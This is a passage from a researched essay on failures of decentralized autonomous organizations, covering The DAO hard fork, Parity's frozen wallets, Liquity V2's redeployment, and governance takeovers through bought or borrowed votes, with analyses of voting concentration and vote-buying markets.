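On July 15, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one" and that no single body could make it. A poll called carbonvote would therefore determine the default setting in Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum. Holders had about a day's notice and got one vote per ether. They voted with 4.5 million ether, 5.5% of the 82 million in existence. Of that 4.5 million, 87% was for the fork and 13% against. A single address supplied about a quarter of the support. The fork would have won without that address, but the fork's declared supporters held less than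 5% of all ether.

The fork took effect on July 20. It moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs, including funds that volunteers had rescued, into a recovery contract where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85% of miners had adopted the fork and that 4.5 million ether had already reached token holders. The fork left the attacker's transactions in the record and added a transfer that the old rules would have forbidden. Ethereum's specification still includes that transfer. In the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, the entry for the fork block is an instruction to take ether from a list of accounts.

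### "Code is law" and the arguments over the fork

Some miners and users refused the change and continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the proceeds. Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains, as Buterin (2016) told users in *Onward from the Hard Fork*. The Foundation put its resources into the new chain.

The dissenters' slogan, "code is law", can be read as a description or a principle. The description is that nobody can reverse what a program on the blockchain does. The fork showed that this is false when enough users agree to override the program. Ethereum Classic defended the principle, which is that nobody should override the program even when they can.

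In its declaration of independence, Ethereum Classic (2016) conceded that rescuing The DAO's investors "felt right" at first. It objected that Ethereum had promised applications that would run exactly as programmed, without third-party interference. If users could undo one valid transaction because they disliked the result, every transaction depended on their continued approval. The declaration also appealed to fungibility, meaning that one coin is worth the same as any other. If the network would confiscate ether because of how its owner had got it, a coin's value depended on its history. The signatories also doubted that anyone in a community spread across many countries, with different laws and beliefs, had the standing to decide which transactions were wrong.

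They also criticized the procedure, and the record supports them. According to the declaration, the developers first described the carbonvote poll as unofficial and then relied on it. The poll had a day's notice and a turnout of 5.5%, which is weak evidence of consensus. It only chose a default, which each operator could reverse, but defaults strongly influence decisions, particularly when people have a few days to decide.

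Supporters of the fork argued that users would lose trust in Ethereum if it let a thief keep the money, and that a network's rules must leave room for intervention in extreme cases. The size of the theft also mattered, because one unknown person would have owned a twentieth of all ether at a time when Ethereum's developers already planned to replace miners with holders who put up ether as a deposit. On the day of the drain, Sirer wrote in Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), "There is no good solution here."

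"Code is law" is a weak legal claim. The argument that the withdrawal was valid because the code permitted it is "dubious", according to Hinkes. Contracts on a blockchain control assets that belong to people, and the law governs both. Hinkes concludes that no combination of code and legal drafting can reliably prevent lawsuits over the result. But a court can give orders only to people, and The DAO had no officers who could have obeyed an order to return the ether. A change to the network was therefore probably the only remedy that could work in time.

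Ethereum Classic's history shows that people have to do a lot of work to keep a ledger fixed. Its principles allow forks that repair or upgrade the technology, and in 2017 its users adopted one that capped the supply of coins. A greater problem was that most miners had left, which made the chain easier to attack. In January 2019, and again in August 2020, attackers gained a majority of the chain's mining power, rewrote recent blocks and spent the same coins twice. Estimated losses were about $1.1 million in the first attack and more than $7 million in the second. The community's principled refusal to alter the ledger had not protected it from these attacks. The chain survived, and was still running in November 2026.

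### Parity's frozen wallets

Parity Technologies made a popular multi-signature wallet, a contract that releases money only when several owners approve. To keep fees down, all the wallets used the rules in a single shared contract, called a library. This resembled an upgradeable contract, except that nobody could point the wallets at a different library.

On November 6, 2017, a user called devops199 found that the library had no owner, took ownership of it and then deleted it, apparently by mistake. The deletion froze 513,774.16 ether in 587 wallets, according to Parity's post-mortem, as quoted by the security company Sophos. Early estimates valued the ether at about $150 million. More than 300,000 of it belonged to the Web3 Foundation's team, according to OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded*. The foundation backs the blockchain project Polkadot.

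Parity had been warned here too. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* recounts that a user on the code-sharing site GitHub pointed out the weakness in August and recommended a simple precaution. Parity read this as a suggested enhancement and left it for a later update. According to Finance Magnates, the company also admitted that the freeze could not have happened without the library's self-destruct function. The function had no purpose in a component that hundreds of other contracts relied on.

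Fortune (2017) quoted the researcher Patrick McCorry as writing that only a hard fork could bring the library back. In April 2018, the developer Afri Schoedon proposed one in *EIP-999*. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP) is a formal request to change the network or its standards. This one would have restored a patched version of the library that nobody could take over or delete.

The case for recovering the Parity funds was straightforward because nobody had stolen them and nobody else claimed them. In CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*, Nick Johnson, another Ethereum developer, said he favoured recovery when it was cheap relative to the sum, the owner was unambiguous and the money was definitely stuck. He thought the Parity wallets met all three conditions.

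Opponents mostly worried about future requests, since many other people had lost ether through mistakes. *Contract revival EIP specification drafts*, by 5chdn (Schoedon's username), cites an earlier count of more than 3,500 ether stuck in roughly 300 contracts without any code. Several commenters argued that if developers could choose which losses to reverse, people with large losses would have a strong incentive to bribe them or manipulate public opinion. Others said that Parity had been careless with other people's money and that a bailout would encourage more carelessness. One participant in the *EIP-999* discussion promised to maintain an unforked chain if the proposal went ahead, which would have meant another split.

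Schoedon noticed that the objections conflicted. Critics of an earlier proposal, EIP-867, which would have set up a standard process for recovering lost funds, had said that recoveries should be rare exceptions. When Schoedon then asked for a single exception in EIP-999, critics complained that everybody should have the same chance. Both objections could be sincere, and they may have come from different people, but together they ruled out every kind of recovery. Ethereum's developers never adopted EIP-999, and the ether stayed frozen.

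### Why Ethereum rescued one group and not the other

Fault does not explain the difference. Both groups had relied on code with a known weakness that the people responsible for the code had underestimated. If anything, Parity's customers had the simpler claim, since restoring their access would have taken nothing from anyone.

Timing probably mattered more. In July 2016, doing nothing meant letting the attacker take the money within days, so those who wanted to wait were in practice taking a side. The Parity ether was frozen, so delay hurt only its owners, and opponents of a rescue could win by prolonging the discussion.

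The losses also affected very different numbers of people. The DAO had more than 11,000 investors and held about a sixth of all ether, so a large part of Ethereum's community had a personal stake in the rescue. The frozen wallets held well under 1% of all ether, and more than half of that belonged to one well-connected foundation. Rescuing those funds could look like favouritism, even to people who saw the DAO rescue as self-defence.

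The 2016 fork also made a second rescue harder to justify. It had split off part of Ethereum's community and created a competing chain, and after another rescue its supporters would have struggled to present it as a unique response to an emergency. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive. In both, victims of faulty code had no entitlement to a rescue and no settled procedure for requesting one, so they depended on whether enough miners, developers and users were willing to help.

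### Liquity asks its users to leave

Liquity V2 lets people borrow a stablecoin called BOLD against ether and similar tokens. Its developers deliberately made it immutable and kept no administrative powers. They had taken more care than the founders of The DAO. The security firm Dedaub had completed a second audit in November 2024, and ChainSecurity's *Liquity Bold Audit* found a good level of security. ChainSecurity also called the contracts very complex and cautioned that no audit can uncover every vulnerability.

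According to the team's own log, Liquity's *V2 Redeployment Updates* (2025), someone informed the team on February 12, 2025 of a possible problem in the Stability Pools, where users deposit BOLD to earn a return. The team advised depositors that day to withdraw, and confirmed the problem on February 13. On February 18 it warned that the flaw could cost depositors their money. To the team's knowledge nobody had lost anything, and BOLD remained fully backed.

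Liquity's developers could not patch its unchangeable contracts, so they had to build a second system and persuade everyone to move. They told depositors to close their positions at once, borrowers to repay their loans while BOLD was still easy to buy, and everyone else to sell their BOLD. The old contracts kept running as a "legacy protocol" because nobody could switch them off.

The team planned to relaunch in mid-March, then postponed so outside researchers could compete to find further flaws. More than 800 took part over five weeks. Dedaub's *Liquity V2 Cantina Fixes Review* (2025) reports that they found no major problems, although the team still made changes to strengthen the code. The new version went live on May 19, a little over three months after the first warning.

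The replacement is immutable too. After several rounds of expert review missed a serious flaw, Liquity's developers added more review instead of keeping a key for emergencies. According to their log, other teams were preparing their own copies of Liquity V2, some of them upgradeable. Liquity told the teams with upgradeable copies that they could go ahead as soon as the patched code was public, without waiting for the contest to end, because they could install fixes later.

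### A working exit or a political decision

| | The DAO | Parity wallets | Liquity V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Attacker took 3.6 million ether | 513,774 ether became inaccessible | Flaw put deposits at risk; no known losses |
| Earlier warning | Flaw public for more than a week | Precaution suggested three months before | Report reached the team before any known attack |
| Could users get out alone? | Only by splitting or selling their tokens | No | Yes |
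| Who had to act | Miners and users of the whole network | Miners and users of the whole network | Each Liquity user |
| Outcome | Hard fork returned the money | No fork; ether still frozen | Users moved to a new system |

In all three systems, the blockchain preserved the founders' mistakes along with the code they intended. The outcome depended largely on whether users could still withdraw their money. Liquity's depositors could do so without anybody's permission, so the team only had to warn them. Members of The DAO had to leave through the procedure that contained the flaw, and owners of Parity wallets could not withdraw at all. Their last resort was a political decision about the whole network, made at the discretion of people who mostly had no connection to the contract.

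Liquity was also lucky that the first person to find the flaw reported it. If a thief had found it first, the depositors would have been in much the same position as The DAO's investors, and after the Parity episode they could hardly have counted on a fork.

People close to The DAO saw early on that contracts needed a provision for failure. On the day of the drain, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract unless the community could easily hard-fork the system if a bug emerged. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) include a lawyer's argument that smart contracts need escape hatches. Many later systems rely instead on a security council, like the one that imposed the 2026 freeze on the Arbitrum network. A council avoids a dispute over the whole blockchain but gives the system a controlling party.

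These three cases cannot show how often unchangeable code fails, because they are famous for going wrong and all happened on one blockchain. They are also not typical of what goes wrong in DAOs. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods used in 28 incidents into bribery, control of tokens, deception of human users, and faults in code or protocol. The incidents were spread fairly evenly over the four groups, so most did not involve faulty code, although auditors mainly look for such faults. Even this wider sample contains only systems that somebody attacked. It leaves out immutable contracts that have worked for years, such as the second version of Uniswap with its fixed fees, and without a count of such contracts nobody can calculate a failure rate.

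## Takeovers by bought or borrowed votes

If a DAO's members can vote to replace its code, they can repair a fault, which Parity's customers could not do even though they knew what had gone wrong. But whoever wins the vote controls the code and the money. In 14 of the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected, someone used tokens they had bought, borrowed or already held to try to win a vote for their own ends. Nine incidents involved faults in code or protocol, nine involved the websites voters use or their habits, and four involved bribery, with eight incidents combining methods. Control of tokens was the most common method by a clear margin, although the paper describes the spread as fairly even.

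In this kind of takeover, the contracts run as written, and the attacker follows the same procedure that Uniswap's members used to change their fees.

### Three takeovers in 2022 and 2023

Build Finance was a DAO that funded new crypto ventures. On February 9, 2022, a member proposed a change that would let them create new BUILD tokens at will. Other members noticed, urged each other on Discord to vote against it, and defeated it. The DAO relied on its members to notice such proposals, and they missed a second one the next day, which passed. The attacker created more than a billion tokens, exchanged them for other people's money in the trading pools and left with about $470,000. The attacker had bought at least some of the votes on exchanges, though nobody has published a total price. The members asked for the money back without success and no longer had the votes to do anything else.

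On April 17, 2022, an attacker used borrowed votes to take over Beanstalk, a stablecoin project. The votes came from a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. The loan of about $1 billion gave the attacker a two-thirds majority, enough to pass a proposal whose text described a donation to Ukraine. An emergency provision allowed a majority of that size to act immediately, so nobody had time to object. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

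Beanstalk's developers could have learned from MakerDAO, a larger stablecoin project. In February 2020, researchers warned MakerDAO that an attacker might use borrowed votes to take about half a billion dollars. That October, another project used a flash loan to speed up a MakerDAO vote, and MakerDAO then added safeguards.

The takeover of Tornado Cash depended on deceiving the voters. Tornado Cash, then under US sanctions, mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. In May 2023 an attacker bought some of its governance tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the members had already accepted. The members approved it, so the attacker didn't have to buy their votes. A hidden feature let the attacker replace the approved code after the vote, take control of the governance system and withdraw tokens from it. Comparing the proposal's description with its function calls,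 as L2BEAT did for Uniswap, would not have been enough to catch this, because the code could change later.

### BonkDAO and its 1% quorum

BonkDAO manages a treasury for BONK, a token on the Solana blockchain. On June 30, 2026, somebody submitted a proposal that supposedly rewarded members for voting yes. According to the security firm Halborn, a hidden clause transferred 4.43 trillion BONK from the treasury to the attacker. Approval required yes votes equal to about 1% of all BONK, and the attacker bought that much BONK on the exchanges Bybit and Binance for about $4.4 million.

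The attacker bought just enough tokens to meet the quorum, 882.1 billion against a threshold of 879.95 billion, according to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous account on a site that covers crypto thefts. Other members cast about 710 million votes against the proposal, less than a thousandth of the attacker's total, according to the security company Hypernative (2026). The vote closed on July 6, and the treasury's tokens left in the same transaction. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) puts the loss at $21.2 million, slightly above Halborn's estimate of $20 million. It attributes the loss to a quorum that cost less to meet than the treasury was worth, and to the lack of a timelock or any second approval.

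Bonk acknowledged the theft about eight hours after the vote closed, and investigators identified exchange wallets connected to it. Even a one-day timelock would probably have given the team enough time to stop the transfer, if somebody had the power to cancel it. Members had almost a week to read the proposal, but the attacker bought the tokens only in the last two days, so members had much less time to see that it might pass.

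### Term Finance and the veto that nobody used

Term Finance runs fixed-rate lending markets on Ethereum. Until August 2026 it also offered vaults, which pooled deposits and lent them out. A curator could change a vault's settings only after a seven-day delay, during which depositors could vote to veto the change. But to vote, depositors first had to convert their vault shares into voting tokens, and hardly anyone did.

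Nexus Mutual, a company that sells cover against such losses, reports in *Term Finance Governance Takeover* that nobody voted in five veto votes held between August 2025 and June 2026. Only one account, with 0.05 of a share, could vote in the ether vault. On August 17 an attacker deposited half an ether there, worth about $951 at the time according to Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface*, and obtained more than 90% of the votes. The attacker also gained complete control of five other vaults, which held the dollar stablecoin USDC, by depositing $5 in each.

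On August 23 the attacker took about $8.47 million. That was 68% of all the money in Term's vaults, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). The proposals looked routine, as at Tornado Cash.

The voting rules were conventional. Rekt's *Term Labs* lists a 50% support threshold, a minimum participation of 5% and a voting period of just over six days. However, the system measured participation against the voting tokens in existence, not against deposits, so a single share could meet the minimum. A successful vote could also cancel the seven-day delay. By winning the vote, the attacker got past both the delay and the depositors' veto.

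Some depositors reacted, mostly too late. The largest depositor in the ether vault converted 2,837 shares more than an hour after the money had gone. Other late conversions reduced the attacker's share below half in two USDC vaults, and Nexus Mutual credits the effort with saving two ether strategies. Term Labs, the company behind the protocol, then closed all the vaults to new deposits, removed the DAOs' powers and let depositors withdraw whatever remained. It wrote down shares in the ether vault by 97.1%. The attacker later laundered 300 ether through Tornado Cash. Rekt reported that Term Labs had not yet published a complete explanation or a plan to repay depositors. Term Labs' direct lending markets were unaffected.

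### Hifi Finance and a last-minute vote

There is less evidence about Hifi Finance, a lending project. *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (EconoTimes, October 29, 2026) relies on one blockchain researcher, known as Spreek, who said a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of the DAO. The attacker created 25 million governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral then left the protocol. The article gives no price for the votes and reports no recovery of the collateral.

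Hifi had looked vulnerable for some time. At the end of March 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues found that less than 2% of its tokens took part in an average vote. Three accounts each held more tokens than all members together had delegated for voting, so any one of them could have gained a majority. Nobody had the power to cancel a proposal. These figures were more than two years old when the takeover happened, so the attacker may have used a different weakness.

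### What a winning vote costs

Suppose each token costs *p*, a proposal needs *Q* votes for a quorum, and other members cast *O* votes against it. To win without any help, an attacker needs slightly more than the larger of *Q* and *O*, which costs roughly

$$C = p \times \max(Q, O).$$

Control is cheap when *C* is below the value of the assets that a successful proposal can move. The formula ignores the rise in price that a large purchase causes. It also treats the whole purchase as an expense, although the attacker can usually resell the tokens. The real cost of buying *N* tokens is closer to

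$$N(p_0 - p_1) + f,$$

where $p_0$ is the price paid, $p_1$ is the price on resale and $f$ covers fees. With a flash loan, the attacker never carries the risk of a falling price and pays little more than the fee. This is why borrowed votes could defeat Beanstalk even though buying them would have required an enormous amount of capital.

A takeover may destroy confidence in a token, so Feichtinger and colleagues think that a treasury's other assets are the best measure of how tempting a takeover is. BonkDAO is a counterexample, since everything the attacker took was BONK. Hypernative reports that the attacker also got back the tokens used to vote. The attacker therefore bought about 882 billion BONK and ended up with about 5.3 trillion, six times as many. Ignoring fees, the attacker would have lost money only by selling at an average price more than 83% below the purchase price.

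The next table compares the BonkDAO and Term cases with a March 2026 attempt to take over Moonwell, another lending protocol. The Block reports that the Moonwell attacker spent about $1,800 on votes for a proposal that put $1.08 million at risk.

| Target | Cost of the votes | Assets taken or threatened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO | $4.4 million | $20 million taken | 4.5 to 1 |
| Moonwell | $1,800 | $1.08 million threatened | 600 to 1 |
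| Term, ether vault | 0.5 ether | 2,842 ether taken | 5,700 to 1 |
| Term, five USDC vaults | $25 | $1.68 million taken | 67,000 to 1 |

The usual figure for Term, about 8,900 to 1, comes from dividing $8.47 million by $951, and it depends on the price assumed for the attacker's half-ether. The loss estimates imply a price of about $2,400 per ether on the day of the theft, which would make the half-ether worth $1,200 and the overall ratio about 7,000 to 1. Nexus Mutual's claim that control cost less than $30 seems to count only the USDC deposits. The table compares ether with ether and dollars with dollars, so its ratios don't depend on the price of ether.

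BonkDAO has by far the lowest ratio in the table and the largest loss. An attacker needs only enough profit to justify the risk, and a ratio of 4.5 to 1 was enough for someone with $4.4 million. A higher ratio mainly increases the number of people who could afford to try.

### How low turnout and abandonment widen the gap

If every token holder voted, an attacker would need half of all tokens. In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, an average of only 5% of tokens were used in the most recent votes. If a DAO's tokens are worth $100 million in total, outvoting everybody would cost about $50 million, but outvoting a 5% turnout would cost little more than $5 million. At that turnout, a buyer could profit by seizing a treasury of $10 million, which would be worth far less than the tokens needed if everybody voted.

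Buying that many tokens may still be difficult. The same study compared average turnout with the number of tokens for sale on two versions of Uniswap, and supply exceeded turnout in only two of the DAOs. But the comparison leaves out centralized exchanges, so it understates how many tokens an attacker could buy. BonkDAO's attacker bought the necessary votes on two such exchanges.

Low turnout in Term's ether vault doesn't fit the usual explanation that small holders have little influence and little to lose. Each share lost about one ether when 2,842 ether disappeared, so the vault had about 2,840 shares, and the depositor who reacted too late held 2,837 of them. If these figures are right, a single account owned nearly the whole vault and had no vote in it. The account may have pooled money for other people, but whoever ran it had an obvious interest in voting. Converting those shares a week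 earlier would have raised the price of a majority from half an ether to about 2,900 ether, more than the attacker took. The account's owner may simply not have bothered, because voting required an extra step and had never seemed to matter.

Treasury size can also understate what an attacker could take. The study recorded no treasury at Hifi in March 2024, but the attacker could reach users' collateral through the contracts that the DAO governed. Term's vaults were similar. Anyone assessing such a system has to count everything that a vote can move, including money that users don't think of as the DAO's.

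The gap between the price of votes and the money they control tends to grow when a project fades. The token loses value and voters leave, but the contracts keep running and may still hold a lot of money. Synthetify, a Solana project, had been inactive for most of a year when an attacker took about $230,000 in October 2023. Over the previous two months, the attacker had submitted more than 20 proposals, and nobody else had voted on any of them. At Neutron, a blockchain in maintenance mode, votes worth $20,200 controlled $9.5 million, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. A token can also be cheap to control because it is small. BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes* describes a takeover of Token of Power in June 2026, in which the attacker cheaply acquired more than half of the votes.

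Indexed Finance, a portfolio-management project that had declined after an earlier hack, nearly lost its remaining assets in November 2023. An attacker bought tokens and proposed to take the assets, and members only narrowly voted this down. Fearing another attempt, they proposed to hand control to a contract that nobody could operate, which would have put the assets permanently out of reach. A second attacker then appeared with enough votes to win, but the members' proposal would have taken effect a day earlier and left the attacker with nothing. The members used this threat to negotiate, and the attacker withdrew for about $10,000. Afterwards the members transferred control to a wallet shared by former contributors.

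Members can also close the gap between token price and treasury value by paying the treasury out to themselves before an outsider takes over. DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve it and share out its ether, which was worth more than all the tokens combined. Yam Finance's tokens traded at $0.11 in July 2022, when each token's share of the treasury was worth $0.25. That discount gave both outsiders planning a takeover and members wanting a refund a reason to buy.

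### What ordinary safeguards prevent and cost

Public records make safeguards look less effective than they probably are. Thefts attract security firms and reporters, while a proposal that somebody quietly cancels may go unreported. Feichtinger and colleagues built their list from papers, audits, news articles, social media and conversations with experts, so it includes some failed attempts but not those that nobody reported. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) describes one attempt that became public. Binance's monitoring detected a suspicious proposal against an unnamed DAO with a $1.2 million treasury less than 48 hours before the proposal could take effect. Nobody knows how many similar cases there have been, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the successful takeovers.

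**Snapshots.** A snapshot fixes each member's voting power at a set moment. If it is taken in a later block than the proposal's submission, a flash loan is useless because the borrower has already had to repay it. A snapshot at the start of voting would also have excluded tokens bought as late as those at BonkDAO, although a patient attacker could have bought them earlier. But snapshots exclude late defenders too. In many DAOs, tokens count only if members delegate them before the snapshot. Several of the DAOs in the study allowed just one block, a matter of seconds on Ethereum, between a proposal and the start of voting. That delay would stop flash loans but leave almost no time to rally inactive members.

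**Timelocks.** A timelock gives members time to react, and it may force an attacker to hold tokens for longer while their price could fall. It also slows down legitimate repairs. Beanstalk had an emergency route because urgent changes sometimes can't wait. At Term, the delay failed because the body it was supposed to restrain could remove it. A founder who wants a timelock to hold has to protect it from being changed by an ordinary vote, which means that an ordinary vote can't shorten it for an urgent fix either.

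**Quorums.** A higher quorum raises the price of a takeover when few members vote, but it can also prevent a fading project from making decisions. Abracadabra, a stablecoin project that once held more than $6 billion, failed in its first attempt to approve its own closure. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the second attempt passed in October 2026, after the DAO had cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. The lower quorum allowed members to shut the project down, but an attacker could also have met it by buying about $26,000 worth of tokens.

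A quorum does not protect against votes cast in the final minutes, when opponents no longer have time to respond. Lido, a large DAO whose members vote directly, therefore added an objection phase, during which members can vote against a proposal or withdraw their support but cannot add votes in favour. This protects against a surprise like the one reported at Hifi if enough opponents are paying attention.

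The most direct protection is a veto, which lets a trusted group cancel proposals. In July 2022, Yam Finance's team cancelled a disguised proposal that would have given an attacker its $3.1 million treasury. Someone who bought 4% of Yuan Finance's tokens in 2021 took control and drained about $280,000 from trading pools, but the original developers used their veto to protect the treasury. Moonwell's emergency group had similar powers and could have stopped the attempt there even if the proposal had passed. When crypto.news reported on that attempt, most of the votes cast were against the proposal.

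The people with a veto can also obstruct the members they are supposed to protect. A few days before Yam's team stopped the attacker, token holders had voted in an informal poll to be allowed to redeem their tokens for a share of the treasury, but the team called for another vote. Members were able to redeem their tokens a few months later, but the dispute showed how much power the team had. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that such a guardian could block every decision it dislikes, or abuse any access it has to the treasury.

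Designers can avoid some of these compromises by reducing what a vote can do. A DAO might limit how much of its treasury one proposal can spend, or let voters change only a few settings, as the second version of Uniswap does. Someone who bought a majority of the votes there could redirect the protocol's share of the fees but could not move the tokens people had deposited. The same restriction would prevent honest voters from rescuing those deposits if the code were faulty.

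## Vote-buying, concentrated voting power and slow capture

A DAO can move away from its purpose over months or years while every vote follows the rules. Voting power may collect in a few accounts, outsiders may pay for votes, or a large holder may steer money towards their own projects. This governance capture looks much like ordinary politics, so it is harder to recognise than a theft by vote, which is over in minutes and visible to everyone afterwards.

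### How few accounts decide

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. They selected 48 public, active DAOs on Ethereum with large treasuries and read their records as of September 1, 2025. In 39 of the 48, the ten largest holders together had more than half of the voting power.

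In 36 of these DAOs, token holders must register their accounts before they can vote, and on average they had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens. Many of the rest were held by exchanges or lending contracts, which usually don't vote. In 14 DAOs, exchanges and contracts held more tokens than all the registered voters combined.

*Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) measures votes cast instead of tokens held, in 136 DAOs between 2020 and 2022. In the median quarter, the three biggest voters cast 89% of the votes. Tchuente suggests that ordinary members run out of time to read proposals. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, 10% more proposals came with roughly 11% more voters, but above that number they came with only about 6% more. This doesn't prove that the workload drove people away, since a dispute might both produce extra proposals and change who votes.

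Voter turnout is low in nearly all DAOs, though estimates vary with the sample and method. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a literature review, cites an average of about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. It also cites a study of 872 DAOs, which found that the people who built or ran the DAO could decide its votes by themselves in 7.54% of cases, or about 66 DAOs. In the rest, the founders and developers would need other voters' support to defend the original purpose.

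### Concentration in a DAO with six members

Tchuente's main measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists also use to study monopolies. It adds up the squares of everyone's shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens. Ana holds 30, Ben and Chloe hold 20 each, and three other members hold 10 each. The index is 0.3² + 2 × 0.2² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.20, the same as for five equal holders. If one person held all the tokens, the index would be 1.

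| Situation | Largest share | Index | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six members vote independently | 30% | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Ana spreads her tokens over three accounts | 20% | 0.14 | 2.32 |
| Only Ana, Ben and Chloe vote | 43% | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| All six vote, but Ana, Ben and Chloe always agree | 70% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

In the second row, the DAO appears less concentrated, although Ana has the same power as before. In the last row, one group controls the DAO, and nobody could discover that from the token balances alone.

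Two of Tchuente's figures are also inconsistent. If three voters cast 89% of the votes, the index is at least 0.26, its value when the three have equal shares, but the paper's median index is 0.24. The two medians can't both describe the same set of vote shares, so the 89% is best read as an approximation.

### Counting blocs instead of accounts

The table's last column, min-entropy, is the measure that Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, use for most of their results. Their method, which builds on Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, treats voters with closely aligned interests as a single bloc. It then measures how evenly the tokens are spread over the blocs. With min-entropy, only the largest bloc matters:

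$$\text{min-entropy} = -\log_2(\text{share of the largest bloc}).$$

A bloc with half the tokens gives a value of 1, and a bloc with all of them gives 0. Splitting tokens across several accounts doesn't change the value, because accounts with the same owner belong to the same bloc.

Nobody can observe interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues infer them from how people voted on ten proposals at a time. They tested the method on Uniswap, whose informal polls are meant to build agreement before the binding vote. Average min-entropy fell from 0.78 in the polls to 0.66 in the binding votes, which corresponds to the largest bloc growing from about 58% to about 63%. A measure based on balances would have missed the change, since it didn't require anyone to buy or sell tokens.

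The test also shows the method's main limit in detecting capture, which is that members form a large bloc both when they all support a sensible security fix and when somebody has paid them. The paper suggests giving less weight to proposals designed for broad support, but somebody still has to judge which proposals those are.

The two research groups reach different conclusions about whether delegation concentrates power, but both can be right because they make different comparisons. Fábrega and colleagues count all inactive holders as one enormous bloc, so they find that delegation usually spreads power by dividing that bloc among several representatives. Pahari and colleagues compare delegated votes with direct holdings and find the delegated votes more concentrated. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the ten largest delegates' share of voting power was 19.5 percentage points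 higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. Delegation brings idle votes into use, but it places many of them with a few well-known people.

Whoever writes the ballot may also have power over the vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) finds that votes vary systematically with the ballot author's own choice, an option's stance and its position on the list.

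### Open markets for votes

Curve, an exchange used mainly for stablecoins, gives the most votes to holders who lock their tokens for four years. Locking is a good defence against sudden takeovers, because an attacker can't sell before the price falls. In Pahari and colleagues' sample, no DAO that requires locking had suffered a takeover with bought tokens.

But few people want to lock up their tokens for four years, so companies and protocols offer to do it for them. The largest at Curve is Convex, which locks a user's tokens permanently and issues a tradable substitute. The user collects most of the income and can sell the substitute at any time, but Convex gets the votes. A rule meant to reward long-term commitment has therefore separated the votes from the people who own the money. Convex held 53% of Curve's voting power when Pahari and colleagues measured it, and similar services held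 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

These votes have a market value because they decide which of Curve's trading pools receive newly issued tokens. A project that wants more trading in its currency can pay voters to vote for its pool. Votium is an open marketplace for such payments. Another service, Paladin, lends the voting rights to tokens without lending the tokens themselves. Feichtinger and colleagues found that Paladin had too few tokens available for anyone to take over a DAO with them alone.

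Small holders have good reason to sell their votes, even on a proposal that would hurt all of them. Imagine a DAO with 10,000 equal holders and a proposal that would cost them $10 million in total, or $1,000 each. If each holder thinks their own vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the result, selling it costs them $1 on average. A $2 offer is then worth accepting, and a buyer who paid that to just over half of the holders could pass the proposal for about $10,000.

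Delegates could be even cheaper to bribe, since they control votes on tokens they don't own and lose nothing when the price falls. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that most delegates are publicly known, at least by a pseudonym, so they risk their reputations and perhaps prosecution. But the law may not deter everyone, since Fábrega and colleagues say vote-buying is increasingly legal in corporate proxy voting and may well be legal in DAOs.

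### Hidden vote-buying

Members can watch an open market for votes and react to it. In 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels argued that vote-buying groups could also form in secret. Such a group, which they called a "Dark DAO", would pay participants only if they voted as directed, and outsiders could not tell who had joined or even that the group existed. A secret ballot normally makes bribery unreliable because the buyer can't check how the seller voted, but a Dark DAO would let the buyer check.

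Austgen and colleagues later built a prototype for Ethereum, showing that the idea was technically feasible. As of 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO. Because a successful one would be hard to find, this is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for an open market.

Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because voting power in DAOs is so concentrated. Someone who wants to win a vote can approach a few large holders and doesn't need a secret system to coordinate thousands of small ones. Spreading votes more widely would protect a DAO from its biggest holders, but it would also make secret, large-scale bribery more useful.

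### Steem: a purchased stake and borrowed deposits

Steem, a social media blockchain launched in 2016, paid people for popular posts. Its token holders elected 20 leading operators, called witnesses, who ran the network and could change its rules. Each account could give the full weight of its tokens to each of up to 30 candidates, so the largest bloc could fill every seat instead of a proportionate number.

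Steemit Inc., the company behind Steem's main website, owned about a fifth of all the tokens. It had acquired them cheaply at the start and had said it would spend them on developing the network and not use them to vote for witnesses, but no code enforced this. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought the company and its tokens.

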